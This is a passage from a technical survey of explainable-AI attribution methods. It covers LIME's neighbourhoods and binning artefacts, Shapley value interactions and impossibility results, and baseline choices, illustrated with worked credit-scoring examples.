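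The bandwidth ν in LIME's weights, exp(−D²/(2ν²)), sets the size of the neighbourhood, because the weights fall more slowly with the distance D, measured in switches, when ν is larger. The table combines this account with those of Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, and Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*. Its weights follow from the default bandwidths they give, which are √(0.75d) for tabular data with d features and 0.25 for text and images.

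| | Tables | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A switch represents | The original value's bin | A distinct word | A patch of similar pixels |
| Sampling | Pick a random bin for each feature | Pick how many words to delete, then which ones | Switch off each patch with probability 1/2 |
| Effect of switching off | A value from another bin | Every occurrence of the word disappears | The patch takes on its average color |
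| Weight when a share s of the switches is off | exp(−s/1.5) | exp(−8(1 − √(1 − s))²) | Same as for text |
| Number of samples | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

These neighbourhoods are very wide. An artificial applicant who falls in a different bin from the real one on every feature still gets about half the weight of one who matches on all of them. A typical artificial image, with half its patches removed, also gets about half the maximum weight. In tables, a one-dollar difference in income can put an artificial applicant in a different bin from the real one and lower the applicant's weight, while a 10,000-dollar difference within the same bin has no effect.

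### What the coefficients measure

The first theoretical result, from Garreau and von Luxburg's *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), was encouraging. They studied a simplified version of LIME for tabular data, with samples weighted by ordinary distance. For a linear model, they proved that with many samples each coefficient is approximately proportional to the model's partial derivative with respect to that feature. Features the model doesn't use get coefficients close to zero.

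However, the constant of proportionality differs between features. In one test, the model was 10x₁ − 10x₂, and eight other features had no effect on its output. Its two slopes are equally steep, but at a bandwidth of 1 the explanation's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. At a bandwidth of 0.53, the second coefficient was zero but the first was not. Each coefficient compares the weighted average output inside the case's bin with the weighted average outside it. Changing the bandwidth changes both averages, and at 0.53 they are equal for x₂.

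With the default weights, the bandwidth drops out of the formula for linear models, but the choice of bins can still reduce a feature's coefficient to zero. The coefficient equals the feature's weight in the model times the difference between the average value in the case's bin and the average over the other bins. Suppose a feature with a weight of 1 is spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the case has the value 1. With four bins, the averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the case is in the third, so the coefficient is 2.5 − (−0.83) = 3.33. With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and the case is in the middle bin, so the coefficient is 0 and would be 0 even if the feature's weight were 1,000. When Garreau and von Luxburg switched from four bins to five in a test with ten such features, all ten coefficients dropped to nearly zero.

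With four bins, every value between 0 and 5 gets a coefficient of 3.33, and values just below 0 get −3.33, although the model's slope is 1 everywhere. These coefficients make sense as comparisons with the other bins, since a value just below 0 does lower the output relative to most of them. Read this way, a zero in the middle of five bins is no stranger than a Shapley value of zero for an average applicant. But someone who reads −3.33 as a slope would conclude that raising the feature lowers the score, and even when the coefficient is read as a comparison, it shouldn't depend on whether a programmer chose four bins or five.

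For nonlinear models, the bandwidth can determine whether a feature's coefficient is positive or negative. Garreau and von Luxburg found this for a model of wine quality, and Mardaoui and Garreau found it in a text where the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

Another artefact comes from counting bins instead of measuring distance. A tree with two features might output zero everywhere except in one small rectangle. A case far above this rectangle but in the same column of bins gets a large coefficient for the horizontal feature, even though the model's output is constant around that case. When that feature's switch is on, the artificial cases stay in the column that contains the rectangle, which raises their average output. Garreau and von Luxburg reproduced the effect with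 a trained tree, but they expect it to be less visible with many features because such alignments become rarer.

When LIME explains a linear image model, a patch's coefficient is the sum over its pixels of the pixel's weight times the difference between the pixel and its replacement. By default, the replacement is the patch's average colour, so a patch of uniform colour gets a coefficient of exactly zero, however heavily the model relies on it. Garreau and Mardaoui also compared LIME's top five patches with those from Integrated Gradients, which they summed over each patch, using the masked image as the baseline. In these 2021 tests, the overlap (shared patches divided by all patches on either list) was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.35 for the much larger InceptionV3, against 0.05 for a random choice. The resemblance is consistent with LIME's wide neighbourhood, since both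 methods depend on the model's behaviour all the way to the masked image and not just near the photograph.

### What happens when the bandwidth shrinks

Shrinking the bandwidth makes LIME more local, but it can also reduce every coefficient to zero. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, found this at a bandwidth of 0.1 with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, trained on wine data. Almost all the weight had gone to the explained case itself, and a constant function fits a single point perfectly.

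They identify two causes. LIME ignores the bandwidth when it draws samples and uses it only to weight them afterwards, so a narrow bandwidth gives nearly all of them negligible weight. The switches are also discrete, so no sample can be closer to the original than one with a single part fully replaced. The wine experiment had binning turned off, so its features were not discrete and the sampling must have been the cause there.

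A third factor is the small penalty on large coefficients in LIME's regression. Garreau and von Luxburg state that all coefficients vanish as the bandwidth goes to zero, but the weighted fit alone can't cause this, because their formula for linear models doesn't contain the bandwidth. For the product x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), the coefficients approach 6 as the bandwidth shrinks if there is no penalty. With the default penalty, 5,000 samples and a bandwidth of 0.1, they are smaller than 10⁻¹⁷, because the weights on the other versions of the input are so small that the penalty outweighs them. Removing the penalty would prevent the collapse in this case, but it wouldn't make LIME local in the sense of a gradient, because the closest alternative to the original would still have a whole feature deleted.

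S-LIME solves both problems by drawing samples from a continuous distribution whose width is the bandwidth, and weighting them equally. For images, it fades patches slightly towards the baseline instead of removing them. For tabular data, it adds Gaussian noise to the case being explained. If the model is smooth, the coefficients approach its gradient as the bandwidth shrinks. The method can't handle text, because a word is either present or absent.

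The 2022 experiments compared the two methods at the bandwidths where each fitted best. For a small neural network trained on the COMPAS data, S-LIME's surrogate explained 79 percent of the variation in the model's output and LIME's explained 31 percent. Part of this advantage is automatic, because each surrogate was scored on its own neighbourhood and almost any smooth function is close to linear in a small enough one. A fairer test used models whose important features were known. For logistic regression on COMPAS, S-LIME found all of these features and LIME found 52 percent. For decision trees on the same data, S-LIME found 66 percent and LIME found 65 percent. A tree's output is constant between its splits, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a very local explanation is correct but doesn't show which features matter.

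### Choosing a region and guaranteeing it

No single bandwidth suits every case. Gaudel and colleagues found that the best-fitting bandwidths for three inputs to a deep network that classified time series were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. *Regional Explanations* reports that a slight change of bandwidth could greatly change LIME's coefficients on a German dataset of 1,000 credit applicants. It also notes that the true local importance, which could guide the choice of bandwidth, is unknown in practice.

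Recent methods try to adapt the neighbourhood to the case. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, describes one that adjusts the weighting automatically while fitting the surrogate and another that lets the user adjust it. *ABLE* (2025) builds its local models from adversarial pairs, found by searching for small changes that alter the model's decision. *Green LIME* (2025) focuses on wasted samples. Many of LIME's samples are so far from the case that they have almost no weight, and when the sample is small and the bandwidth narrow, two runs can give contradictory explanations.

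More samples reduce that kind of randomness, but they can't correct a surrogate that fits the wrong thing. In experiments on four datasets, *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) found that its explainers had a lower error with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000. Their accuracy and theoretical guarantee both improved as the neighbourhood shrank, except on COMPAS, where the model seemed to have little local structure to capture. But the guarantee is very conservative. On the Adult dataset, it required about 10¹¹ samples, although about 1,000 were enough in practice.

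Another approach takes an existing explanation and measures how far from the case it holds. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) use only the model's outputs to look for the largest cube around the case within which, with high probability, the explanation's fidelity stays above a chosen level. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (2024) uses a box that can be longer in some directions than in others, and requires the surrogate to stay within a fixed error of the model everywhere inside it. If an explanation wrongly treats a feature as unimportant, the box is narrow along that feature, which shows that the explanation holds only for small changes in it.

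Suppose we allow an error of 0.1 for the rippled model. The line with a slope of 11 stays within this limit up to a distance of 0.054 from zero. The line with a slope of 0.97 exceeds it at 0.01, even though it describes the overall trend well. A guarantee about the largest error thus favors the steep line and its tiny region. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the underlying conflict between fidelity at the point and fidelity averaged over a neighbourhood. Smoothing an attribution makes it more stable and often improves the average fidelity, but it can make the explanation less faithful to the model's behaviour at the point.

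The strictness of the guarantee also matters. Günther and colleagues studied anchors, which are rules such as "income above 40,000 and debt below 5,000", reported with the share of matching inputs that get the same decision. A rule with a share of 100 percent is informative even about decision trees of unlimited depth, but one with 99 percent is not, because such a tree can place its exceptions anywhere the rule applies, including at any finite set of other applicants. A rule that holds only with high probability may still be very useful, but a particular applicant who matches it can't rule out being one of the exceptions.

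### Whether a smaller neighbourhood is safer

A small neighbourhood can make an explanation accurate but uninformative. A linear fit to a smooth model gets better as the neighbourhood shrinks. But Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out that if the neighbourhood contains only the case itself, a constant function has no error, and the explanation adds nothing to the prediction.

In high dimensions, requiring even modest accuracy can force an explanation to cover almost none of the data. In one constructed example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and a classifier gives the middle sphere one label and the other two spheres the other. For a case on the outer sphere, any linear explanation over a ball either gets at least one sixth of the data in the ball wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, as in the German credit data,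 that is less than one case in a billion. The example is artificial, but the classifier is about as simple as a curved one can be.

Explanations that cover small regions are also hard for an outsider to check. An auditor who sees only a sample of cases, with the model's decisions and explanations, needs other cases inside an explanation's region to test it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that in the worst case the number of cases needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the data that the smallest region covers. A lender that wanted to avoid scrutiny could therefore make its explanations more local. An auditor who can query the model freely might avoid this limit by creating test cases inside the region.

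Even a correct and verified local explanation may not answer the applicant's question. Suppose that the rippled model is a lender's score, that x is the change in an applicant's income in units of $50,000, and that the score has to rise by 1 for approval. The slope of 11 implies that a raise of about $4,500 would be enough, but that raise would increase the score by only 0.58. The slope of 0.97 implies that the applicant needs a raise of about $51,000. This would work, but the score first reaches the threshold with a raise of about $33,000, which no straight line through the starting point reveals. With a raise of $42,000, the score is below the threshold again.

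Many lenders use models built from trees, whose scores change in steps as income rises. Between steps the gradient is zero, so an explanation based on the gradient would show income making no difference, however close the applicant is to the next step. A line fitted over a wide range of incomes would at least suggest that more income helps, though it may be wrong about how much.

The most direct way to answer the applicant's question about a particular change is to run the model on that change. A counterfactual explanation looks for the closest input that would get the other decision. Günther and colleagues show that, for complicated models, a counterfactual is informative only if it is guaranteed to be the closest one. The guarantee means that no smaller change would work. Without it, the applicant learns that one particular change would work, but not whether a much smaller one would too.

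## Additivity: what happens to interactions between features

Whether a raise helps an applicant may depend on the applicant's debt as well as the size of the raise. In the lender's decision tree, high debt adds 20 points of risk when income is low and none when income is high. An explainer that gives one number to each feature cannot show this interaction separately, so it has to divide the interaction among the features.

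### Linear models, additive models and the linearity axiom

Bordt and von Luxburg define an additive model of order n as a sum of functions that each use at most n features:

f(x) = Σ f_S(x_S), where S runs over all sets of at most n features

The order of an interaction is the number of features that take part in it. At order 1, the model has one curve per feature and no interactions. Order 2 adds a surface for each pair of features. If the maximum order n equals the total number of features, every function counts as additive because the whole function can be a single term, so the definition only restricts a model when n is small.

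A linear model is an order-1 model in which every curve is a straight line. The function x₁² + x₂ is additive but not linear.

The linearity axiom sounds similar, but it is a rule for attribution methods and does not require the model to be linear or even additive. When a model is a sum of single-feature functions, the axiom requires each feature's attribution to depend only on its own function. For example, x₁ must receive the same attribution in x₁² + x₂ as in x₁² + 5x₂³. Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and the gradient all satisfy the axiom, even when applied to a neural network with many interactions, but the axiom does not constrain how they attribute those interactions.

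### How Shapley values divide an interaction

The size of an interaction depends on the baseline. Relative to the baseline (0, 0), the function x₁·x₂ is a pure interaction. Relative to (1, 1), the same function equals

1 + (x₁ − 1) + (x₂ − 1) + (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1)

so each feature now has an effect of its own, and the interaction is smaller. Bordt and von Luxburg call the decomposition that belongs to a given choice the Shapley-GAM. Its constant is the average output. The term for a single feature is the average output with that feature fixed, minus the constant. The term for a pair is the average output with both features fixed, minus the constant and the two single-feature terms. Larger sets follow the same pattern, and each term contains whatever the smaller sets cannot account for.

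In the lender's tree, the average risk is 10 percent. The table shows the other terms and the resulting Shapley values in percentage points.

| Applicants | Income term | Debt term | Interaction | Shapley value of income | Shapley value of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | +5 | +5 | +5 | +7.5 | +7.5 |
| Low income, low debt | +5 | −5 | −5 | +2.5 | −7.5 |
| High income, high debt | −5 | +5 | −5 | −7.5 | +2.5 |
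| High income, low debt | −5 | −5 | +5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that a feature's Shapley value is always its own term plus an equal share of every interaction that includes the feature: half of an interaction between two features, a third of one among three, and so on. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) traces the terms back to work by Hoeffding in 1948 and Harsanyi in 1963. If the features are independent, the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the model's output. In the tree, all three terms have the same variance, so the interaction accounts for a third of the variation in predicted risk.

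For a high earner with high debt, debt has a Shapley value of +2.5, although paying off the debt would not change the predicted risk. The value is the debt term of +5 plus half of the interaction. If this applicant paid off the debt, the attribution to debt would fall from +2.5 to −2.5 and the attribution to income would rise from −7.5 to −2.5, even though income had not changed. The two changes cancel, and the prediction stays at 5 percent.

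Shapley values also can't show whether an interaction exists. At the input (2, 3) with baseline (0, 0), the product x₁·x₂ and the linear function 1.5x₁ + x₂ both return 6, and both have the Shapley values (3, 3). Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the product to 0 but the linear function only to 3. A feature can also get an attribution of zero even though the model uses it. In x₁·x₂ − x₁·x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, x₁ appears in both terms, but it gets half of 1 from the first and half of −1 from the second, for a total of 0.

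### Recovering an additive model

Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values keep interactions separate up to order n. At n = 1 they are the ordinary Shapley values. At n = 2 each pair of features also gets a value, and each feature's value is its Shapley value minus half the sum of the pair values that involve it. For the high earner with high debt, the pair value is −5, so debt gets 2.5 − (−5)/2 = 5. The first three columns of the table show the result. Higher orders need more complicated corrections, which keep the sum of all terms equal to the prediction. When n equals the number of features, the n-Shapley values are the full Shapley-GAM.

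The main theorem shows that if a model is additive of order n, and the explainer breaks the correlations between features when it replaces them, the n-Shapley values equal the terms of the model's own decomposition. Two other interaction explainers, the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap, give the same terms. Ordinary SHAP values therefore recover the curves of any additive model without interactions, whatever their shape, apart from a constant shift.

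Bordt and von Luxburg checked this in 2023 by training an additive model on the Folktables Travel dataset and running KernelSHAP with its default settings. For the feature they plotted, the estimates lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

If n is too low, the explanation can contain effects that the model lacks. One example is the model x₁·x₂·x₃, explained at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. It returns 1 when all three features are on and 0 otherwise, so its decomposition is a single interaction of order 3.

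| Order of the explanation | Each single feature | Each pair | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | – | – |
| 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | – |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The values in every row sum to 1. Turning on one or two features in the model does not change its output, but someone who saw only the explanation of order 2 might conclude that each feature lowers the output by itself and that pairs of features raise it. Allowing some interactions is therefore not automatically safer than allowing none.

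### How much interaction trained models contain

Bordt and von Luxburg measure the interaction in a model by averaging the order of its terms, weighted by their absolute size. If we leave out the constant, the lender's additive model scores 1 and the tree scores 1.33, because the tree's three equally large terms have orders 1, 1 and 2.

In 2023 they applied this measure to four kinds of classifier on four small datasets: an additive model, gradient boosted trees (which add up many small trees), a random forest, and a nearest-neighbour classifier (which predicts from the most similar training cases). The additive model was fairly accurate on all four datasets, but on the more complex ones at least one model with interactions usually did slightly better. The nearest-neighbour classifier had a lot of interaction between features but tended to be less accurate than the additive model.

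So the amount of interaction in a model doesn't measure how much the model has learned, and it is an imperfect measure of how hard the model is to explain. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that a nearest-neighbour prediction can be explained by showing the similar cases, without any attributions. An explainer that assumes additivity would need a large number of interactions to describe the same simple procedure.

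Estimating interactions is also difficult. The exact calculation needs the average output for every subset of features, which is why these experiments used few features. The averages are estimated from a finite sample, and their errors can look like interactions or single-feature effects. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard functions, whose only term is an interaction of a known order. With few samples, the estimates contained spurious effects of lower order. For order 3, these disappeared as the sample grew. For order 7, the estimates reliably revealed the interaction but remained imprecise even with a million samples.

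As a check that takes less computation, *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) suggests training an additive model on the same data as the black box. If the additive model can match the black box's accuracy or reproduce its predictions, Enouen and Liu consider SHAP values generally trustworthy for that dataset. If it can't, the black box may depend on interactions that SHAP has to divide among the features.

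Results differ greatly between types of data. On hourly bike rentals, a neural network had a normalized squared error of 6.6 percent, and an additive model without interactions had 17.4 percent. Much of the difference comes from an interaction between the hour and whether the day is a workday, because commuters rent bikes at rush hour only on workdays. An additive model with a few low-order interactions reached 6.2 percent. In predicting the dominant tree species on a plot of land, a network was 80.4 percent accurate, an additive model without interactions was 72.4 percent accurate, and one with a few interactions was 82.2 percent accurate.

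On photographs of 200 bird species, a standard image network was right 65.0 percent of the time. An additive model that treated each image patch separately was right 33.2 percent of the time, or 46.8 percent when it allowed interactions within blocks of three by three patches. Enouen and Liu conclude that SHAP oversimplifies the network and discards at least 20 percentage points of accuracy.

This figure doesn't directly measure what SHAP loses, because SHAP fits each image separately and its attributions still sum to the network's prediction for that image. The additive model may also have done poorly because it was badly trained, a possibility Enouen and Liu mention. Even if it had matched the network's accuracy, the two could compute different functions. Checking whether the additive model reproduces the network's predictions is a stronger test, especially if the check includes the unusual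 combinations of features on which SHAP runs the network.

### When an attribution cannot answer the question

Even for a model without interactions, a correct Shapley value may not answer a practical question, such as whether increasing a feature would raise the output. For example, with a single feature x and a baseline of 0, the functions x and 4x − 3x² both return 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so the feature gets an attribution of 1 in both cases. But at x = 1 their slopes are 1 and −2, so a small increase in x raises the output of the first and lowers the output of the second.

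*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. The theorem covers questions about how a model behaves near a case, which changes would improve the outcome (recourse), and whether the model depends on something it should ignore (spurious features). It depends on four premises.

One premise is completeness, which forces the attribution in the example to equal the difference between the outputs at 1 and at 0. The gradient does not satisfy completeness, and it distinguishes the two functions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can succeed when the question concerns a small enough neighbourhood.

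The linearity axiom extends the argument to models with many features. Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, so a method could still move credit between features in a way that revealed their slopes. Linearity prevents this in an additive model. When the model depends on only one feature, that feature gets the entire difference in output from the baseline, and its attribution must stay the same when functions of other features are added.

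The class of possible models must also include models that behave differently near the case but give the same attribution. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces and ordinary neural networks meet this condition. Straight lines do not, because an attribution of 1 over a distance of 1 implies a slope of 1. A limit on curvature can also let the attribution constrain the slope. If the slope can change by at most 1 for each unit of x, the slope at x = 1 must be within 0.5 of the attribution, so it is positive. The slope of 4x − 3x² changes by 6 per unit, so this limit excludes it.

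Finally, the baseline must reach outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, so that the model can rise in one place and fall in another. With a baseline of 0.99 instead of 0, the attributions would be 0.01 for x and about −0.02 for 4x − 3x², both with the right sign. SHAP usually averages over a whole dataset, so its baseline reaches far outside the neighbourhood when the question is about a small raise.

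SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both completeness and linearity, so *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) incorrectly describes the theorem as a proof that the two cannot coexist. The theorem limits what a user can infer from methods that satisfy both.

### What "no better than random guessing" means

Suppose a user wants to know whether a small increase in x would lower the output, and applies a test that turns the attribution into yes or no. Sensitivity is the probability that the test returns yes when the true answer is yes, and specificity is the probability that it returns no when the true answer is no. Bilodeau and colleagues take the lowest value of each over all the models in the class, so a test has to work for every model the user cannot rule out.

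Both x and 4x − 3x² give an attribution of 1, so the test must have the same probability of returning yes for each. If that probability is 80 percent, the test is right about 4x − 3x² 80 percent of the time and about x 20 percent of the time. Its sensitivity is then at most 80 percent and its specificity at most 20 percent. Whatever rule the user chooses, the two add up to at most 100 percent, a total the user could also reach by ignoring the attribution and flipping a weighted coin.

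The same argument applies to spurious features. At x = 1, the constant function 0 and the function 4x − 4x² both have an attribution of 0, even though the constant doesn't depend on the feature and the other function has a slope of −4 there.

The theorem guarantees that the test fails on some models, but training might rarely produce such models, as Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore does not imply that SHAP gives the wrong sign for half of all real predictions. However, the models in the example are not unusual. The curve of 4x − 3x² rises to a peak at x = 2/3 and then falls, much as a credit score might respond to the number of accounts an applicant has open.

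Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result in which the attribution has the wrong sign 25 to 50 percent of the time. Such figures can arise when a model's slope varies randomly. Suppose the interval from 0 to 1 is split into k equal pieces, and the model has an independent random slope on each, drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0. The attribution at x = 1 is the average of all k slopes, but the slope at that point is the last one. The two have opposite signs with probability arccos(1/√k)/π.

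| Number of pieces | Probability of the wrong sign |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 100 | 47% |

With more pieces, the last slope has less influence on the average, and the chance that the attribution has the wrong sign approaches one half. But this relies on the strong assumption that the slopes are independent. In many trained models, neighbouring slopes are similar, which makes errors less frequent. The average-case result shows that failures don't require a carefully chosen function, but it can't give the error rate for a particular lender's model.

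More explanations help only if the user also knows something about the model. A second attribution at x = 0.5 would distinguish the two functions, since it is 0.5 for x and 1.25 for 4x − 3x², but a richer class contains other functions that agree at both points. Günther and colleagues show that their negative results, which also concern what a recipient can rule out, hold for any finite number of explanations.

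Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP succeeds on every hypothesis about a class of models if and only if the class contains no interactions. This result makes sense for hypotheses about the terms of the decomposition, such as how much debt by itself adds to this applicant's score, because without interactions the SHAP value is that term. The one-feature example, which has no interactions, shows that the theorem cannot extend to hypotheses about the slope at a single point. Enouen and Liu also prove that Faith-Shap succeeds at order k only if the class contains no interactions among more than k features.

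### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then evaluating the model on inputs relevant to it. In the one-feature example, running the model at 1.01 is enough to show whether that particular increase helps. The function x returns 1.01 there, and 4x − 3x² returns about 0.98.

Some questions concern a whole neighbourhood of an input, such as whether any small change to several features would alter the decision. To answer them, the user can evaluate the model at random points in that neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for this approach, with about 20,000 evaluations giving a sensitivity above 90 percent. In the 2024 version of their paper, they also compare explainers on models trained on eight datasets, plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate. They conclude that repeated evaluation can outperform many more complex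 attribution methods once the task is concrete.

The number of evaluations can grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose a model behaves differently only in a region that covers a tenth of the neighbourhood's width in each feature. With three features, the region takes up a thousandth of the neighbourhood, and about 2,300 random queries have a 90 percent chance of finding it. With six features, the same chance requires about 2.3 million queries. A rejected applicant who asks only about income avoids this problem because all other features stay fixed.

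Querying a model directly requires access to it, which a lender or regulator may have but an applicant usually doesn't. It also requires a specific question. Someone who has no idea which of 500 words influenced a language model can still use attributions to narrow down the possibilities, then test the highest-ranked words on the model itself instead of treating their attributions as the answer.

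### Searching for interactions in language models

Ranking single words works poorly if their effects depend on each other. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Explanation methods that give each word one number assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails". But the positive meaning comes from the two words together, so masking only "never" changes the model's prediction from positive to negative.

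A text of 100 words contains about 79 million sets of up to five words, far too many to test one by one. Kang and colleagues report that earlier methods for explaining interactions could handle only about 20 features. Their method, SPEX, can handle about 1,000 features by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves few words.

SPEX treats the model's output as a function of which words are masked and writes this function as a Fourier sum with one term for each set of words. A term's sign depends on whether the number of masked words in its set is even or odd. SPEX chooses the masks using an error-correcting code, which is normally used to recover messages sent over a noisy channel. Each important set of words leaves a characteristic pattern of sign changes in the outputs, and SPEX decodes this pattern to identify the set without checking every possible set.

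Kang and colleagues tested the method on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. For long inputs, it reproduced the models' outputs on randomly masked texts up to 20 percent better than explainers without interactions. On a dataset where people had marked the sentences needed to answer each question, the interactions agreed with their markings.

For 100 features, SPEX still has to run the model about 20,000 times. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many runs. It fits gradient boosted trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. The trees help because important interactions tend to form a hierarchy. In samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, dropping one feature from an important set left another important set more than 80 percent of the time.

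ProxySPEX reproduced outputs about 15 to 25 percent better than LASSO, a sparse linear surrogate that gives each feature one coefficient. Butler and colleagues note that SHAP can have a negative R² on this test, meaning it predicts the outputs worse than a constant would. This is partly because the test's random masks remove about half of the words, whereas SHAP has to match the model exactly on the full text and on the fully masked text. The comparison with LASSO is fairer, because LASSO is fitted to the same kind of masks that the test uses. As the number of masks grew, LASSO's score stopped improving while ProxySPEX's kept rising, which is good evidence that the interactions missing from LASSO mattered.

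These methods replace the assumption of additivity with an assumption about which interactions are simple. In a Fourier sum, a double negative is simple, because removing one negative flips the meaning and removing both restores it. A rule that requires three particular words is less simple, because it produces eight Fourier terms of equal size, one for each subset of the words, including the empty set. Such a rule looks perfectly hierarchical even if no single word or pair has any effect without the others. Some of the hierarchy that Butler and colleagues found may therefore come from writing the function as a Fourier sum and not from how language models process text. They also found in simulations that the trees do badly when a function has few interactions but no hierarchy.

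*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) instead explains outputs with AND and OR interactions. An AND interaction has an effect only if all of its words are present, and an OR interaction has an effect if any of its words is present. The rule that needs three words is now a single term. Inputs usually had between 50 and 150 important interactions, which were enough to match the language models' outputs on masked texts. Both approaches can therefore reproduce the same outputs well and still list different interactions. A claim that the model uses an interaction is safe only if it specifies the kind of interaction the method is designed to find.

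### The cost to readability

Additive models with interactions can stay readable if each interaction involves only two features, because a heatmap can show each pair. A model with ten features has 45 possible pairs, and a person could examine them all. It also has 120 possible three-feature terms, and a flat plot can't show the whole of such a term at once. The full decomposition has 1,023 terms besides the constant.

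Sparsity reduces these numbers, but perhaps not enough. For a single input, ProxySPEX needs about 200 coefficients to reproduce the output almost as well as its full set does. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to understand than single-feature scores and that using them will require better visualization.

The number of interactions worth showing depends on the question. For the high earner considering paying off a debt, one extra number is enough, because the interaction of −5 cancels the debt term of +5. With 200 coefficients, many of which share words, a reader can't do this sum by eye. A program can add up the terms that change when a particular word is removed, but if the user has already chosen the word, removing it and running the model again is simpler and more accurate.

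## Missing features: baselines, independence and correlation

A text model can still run after a word is deleted, but a credit model with inputs for age, income and debt can't run without an income. To estimate what the credit model would return if the income were unknown, an explainer has to fill in a number, and any rule for choosing that number involves an assumption about how the features relate to each other.

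In a Shapley value, this assumption enters through the value function v(S), which gives the output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley formula averages differences between these outputs. The usual argument for the formula is a proof that it is the only rule satisfying a short list of axioms. But *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) points out that the proof doesn't cover the choice of value function, and that different choices can give very different attributions for the same prediction.

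### Four ways to replace a feature

Suppose an applicant is 22 years old and earns $90,000. Let R be the set of features that are missing. A fixed baseline x′ always supplies the same values for them, such as the average income:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R)

Interventional replacement draws the missing values from the data, whatever the known features are, and averages the outputs:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

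If only the age is known, this method uses the incomes of applicants of all ages. Conditional replacement uses only the values that occur together with the known ones, in this case the incomes of 22-year-olds:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Causal replacement uses the values that the missing features would take if someone changed the known features in the real world:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

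The symbol "do" marks an intervention rather than an observation. The difference matters when an applicant's income is known but their age is missing. People who earn $90,000 tend to be older than average, so conditional replacement draws mostly older ages. But changing someone's income doesn't change their age, so causal replacement draws from the ages of all applicants.

A simple model shows how much this choice matters. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and suppose that in the data x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and both have a mean of 0. We want to explain the output at (1, 1). With neither feature known the output is 0, and with x₁ known it is 1. The methods can differ only in v({2}), the output when just x₂ is known. Interventional replacement draws x₁ from all the data, which gives an average of 0. Conditional replacement gives 1, because x₂ = 1 occurs only with x₁ = 1. The Shapley value of x₂ is half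 of v({2}), because x₂ adds v({2}) if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. It is therefore 0 with interventional replacement and 1/2 with conditional replacement.

| Replacement | Output when only x₂ is known | Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Interventional | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Conditional | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Causal, if x₁ determines x₂ | 0 | (1, 0) |
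| Causal, if x₂ determines x₁ | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The interventional values describe the function, which ignores x₂. The conditional values also describe the data, in which x₂ reveals x₁ perfectly.

The causal values depend on which feature is the copy. The data can't show this, so computing the values requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. Even with a graph, hidden common causes can prevent us from working out the effect of an intervention from observed data. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) makes this easier to check by proving that if the graph and the data determine the effect of setting each feature on its own, they also determine the effect of setting any combination of features. The graph can also save computation by showing that many combinations share the same value. For example, if income affects the outcome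 only through savings, setting income makes no difference once savings are set.

The names are confusing because causal replacement also involves interventions. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) explains that researchers use "interventional" for changes to the algorithm's inputs that ignore any real-world causal links between the features.

### Choosing a baseline

An attribution with a fixed baseline is a comparison with that baseline. Suppose a linear credit score rises by 2 points for every $1,000 of income. An applicant who earns $40,000 gets an attribution of +20 for income if the baseline is $30,000 and −40 if it is $60,000. Both attributions are correct, but income looks like a strength with the first baseline and like the reason for a refusal with the second.

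Sundararajan and Najmi see this flexibility as useful. A feature whose value equals its baseline gets an attribution of zero. For a rejected applicant, they suggest a baseline that uses the applicant's own values for unchangeable features such as age, so that the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. This baseline would be a poor choice for an auditor who suspects age discrimination, because the attribution to age would be zero however the model uses age.

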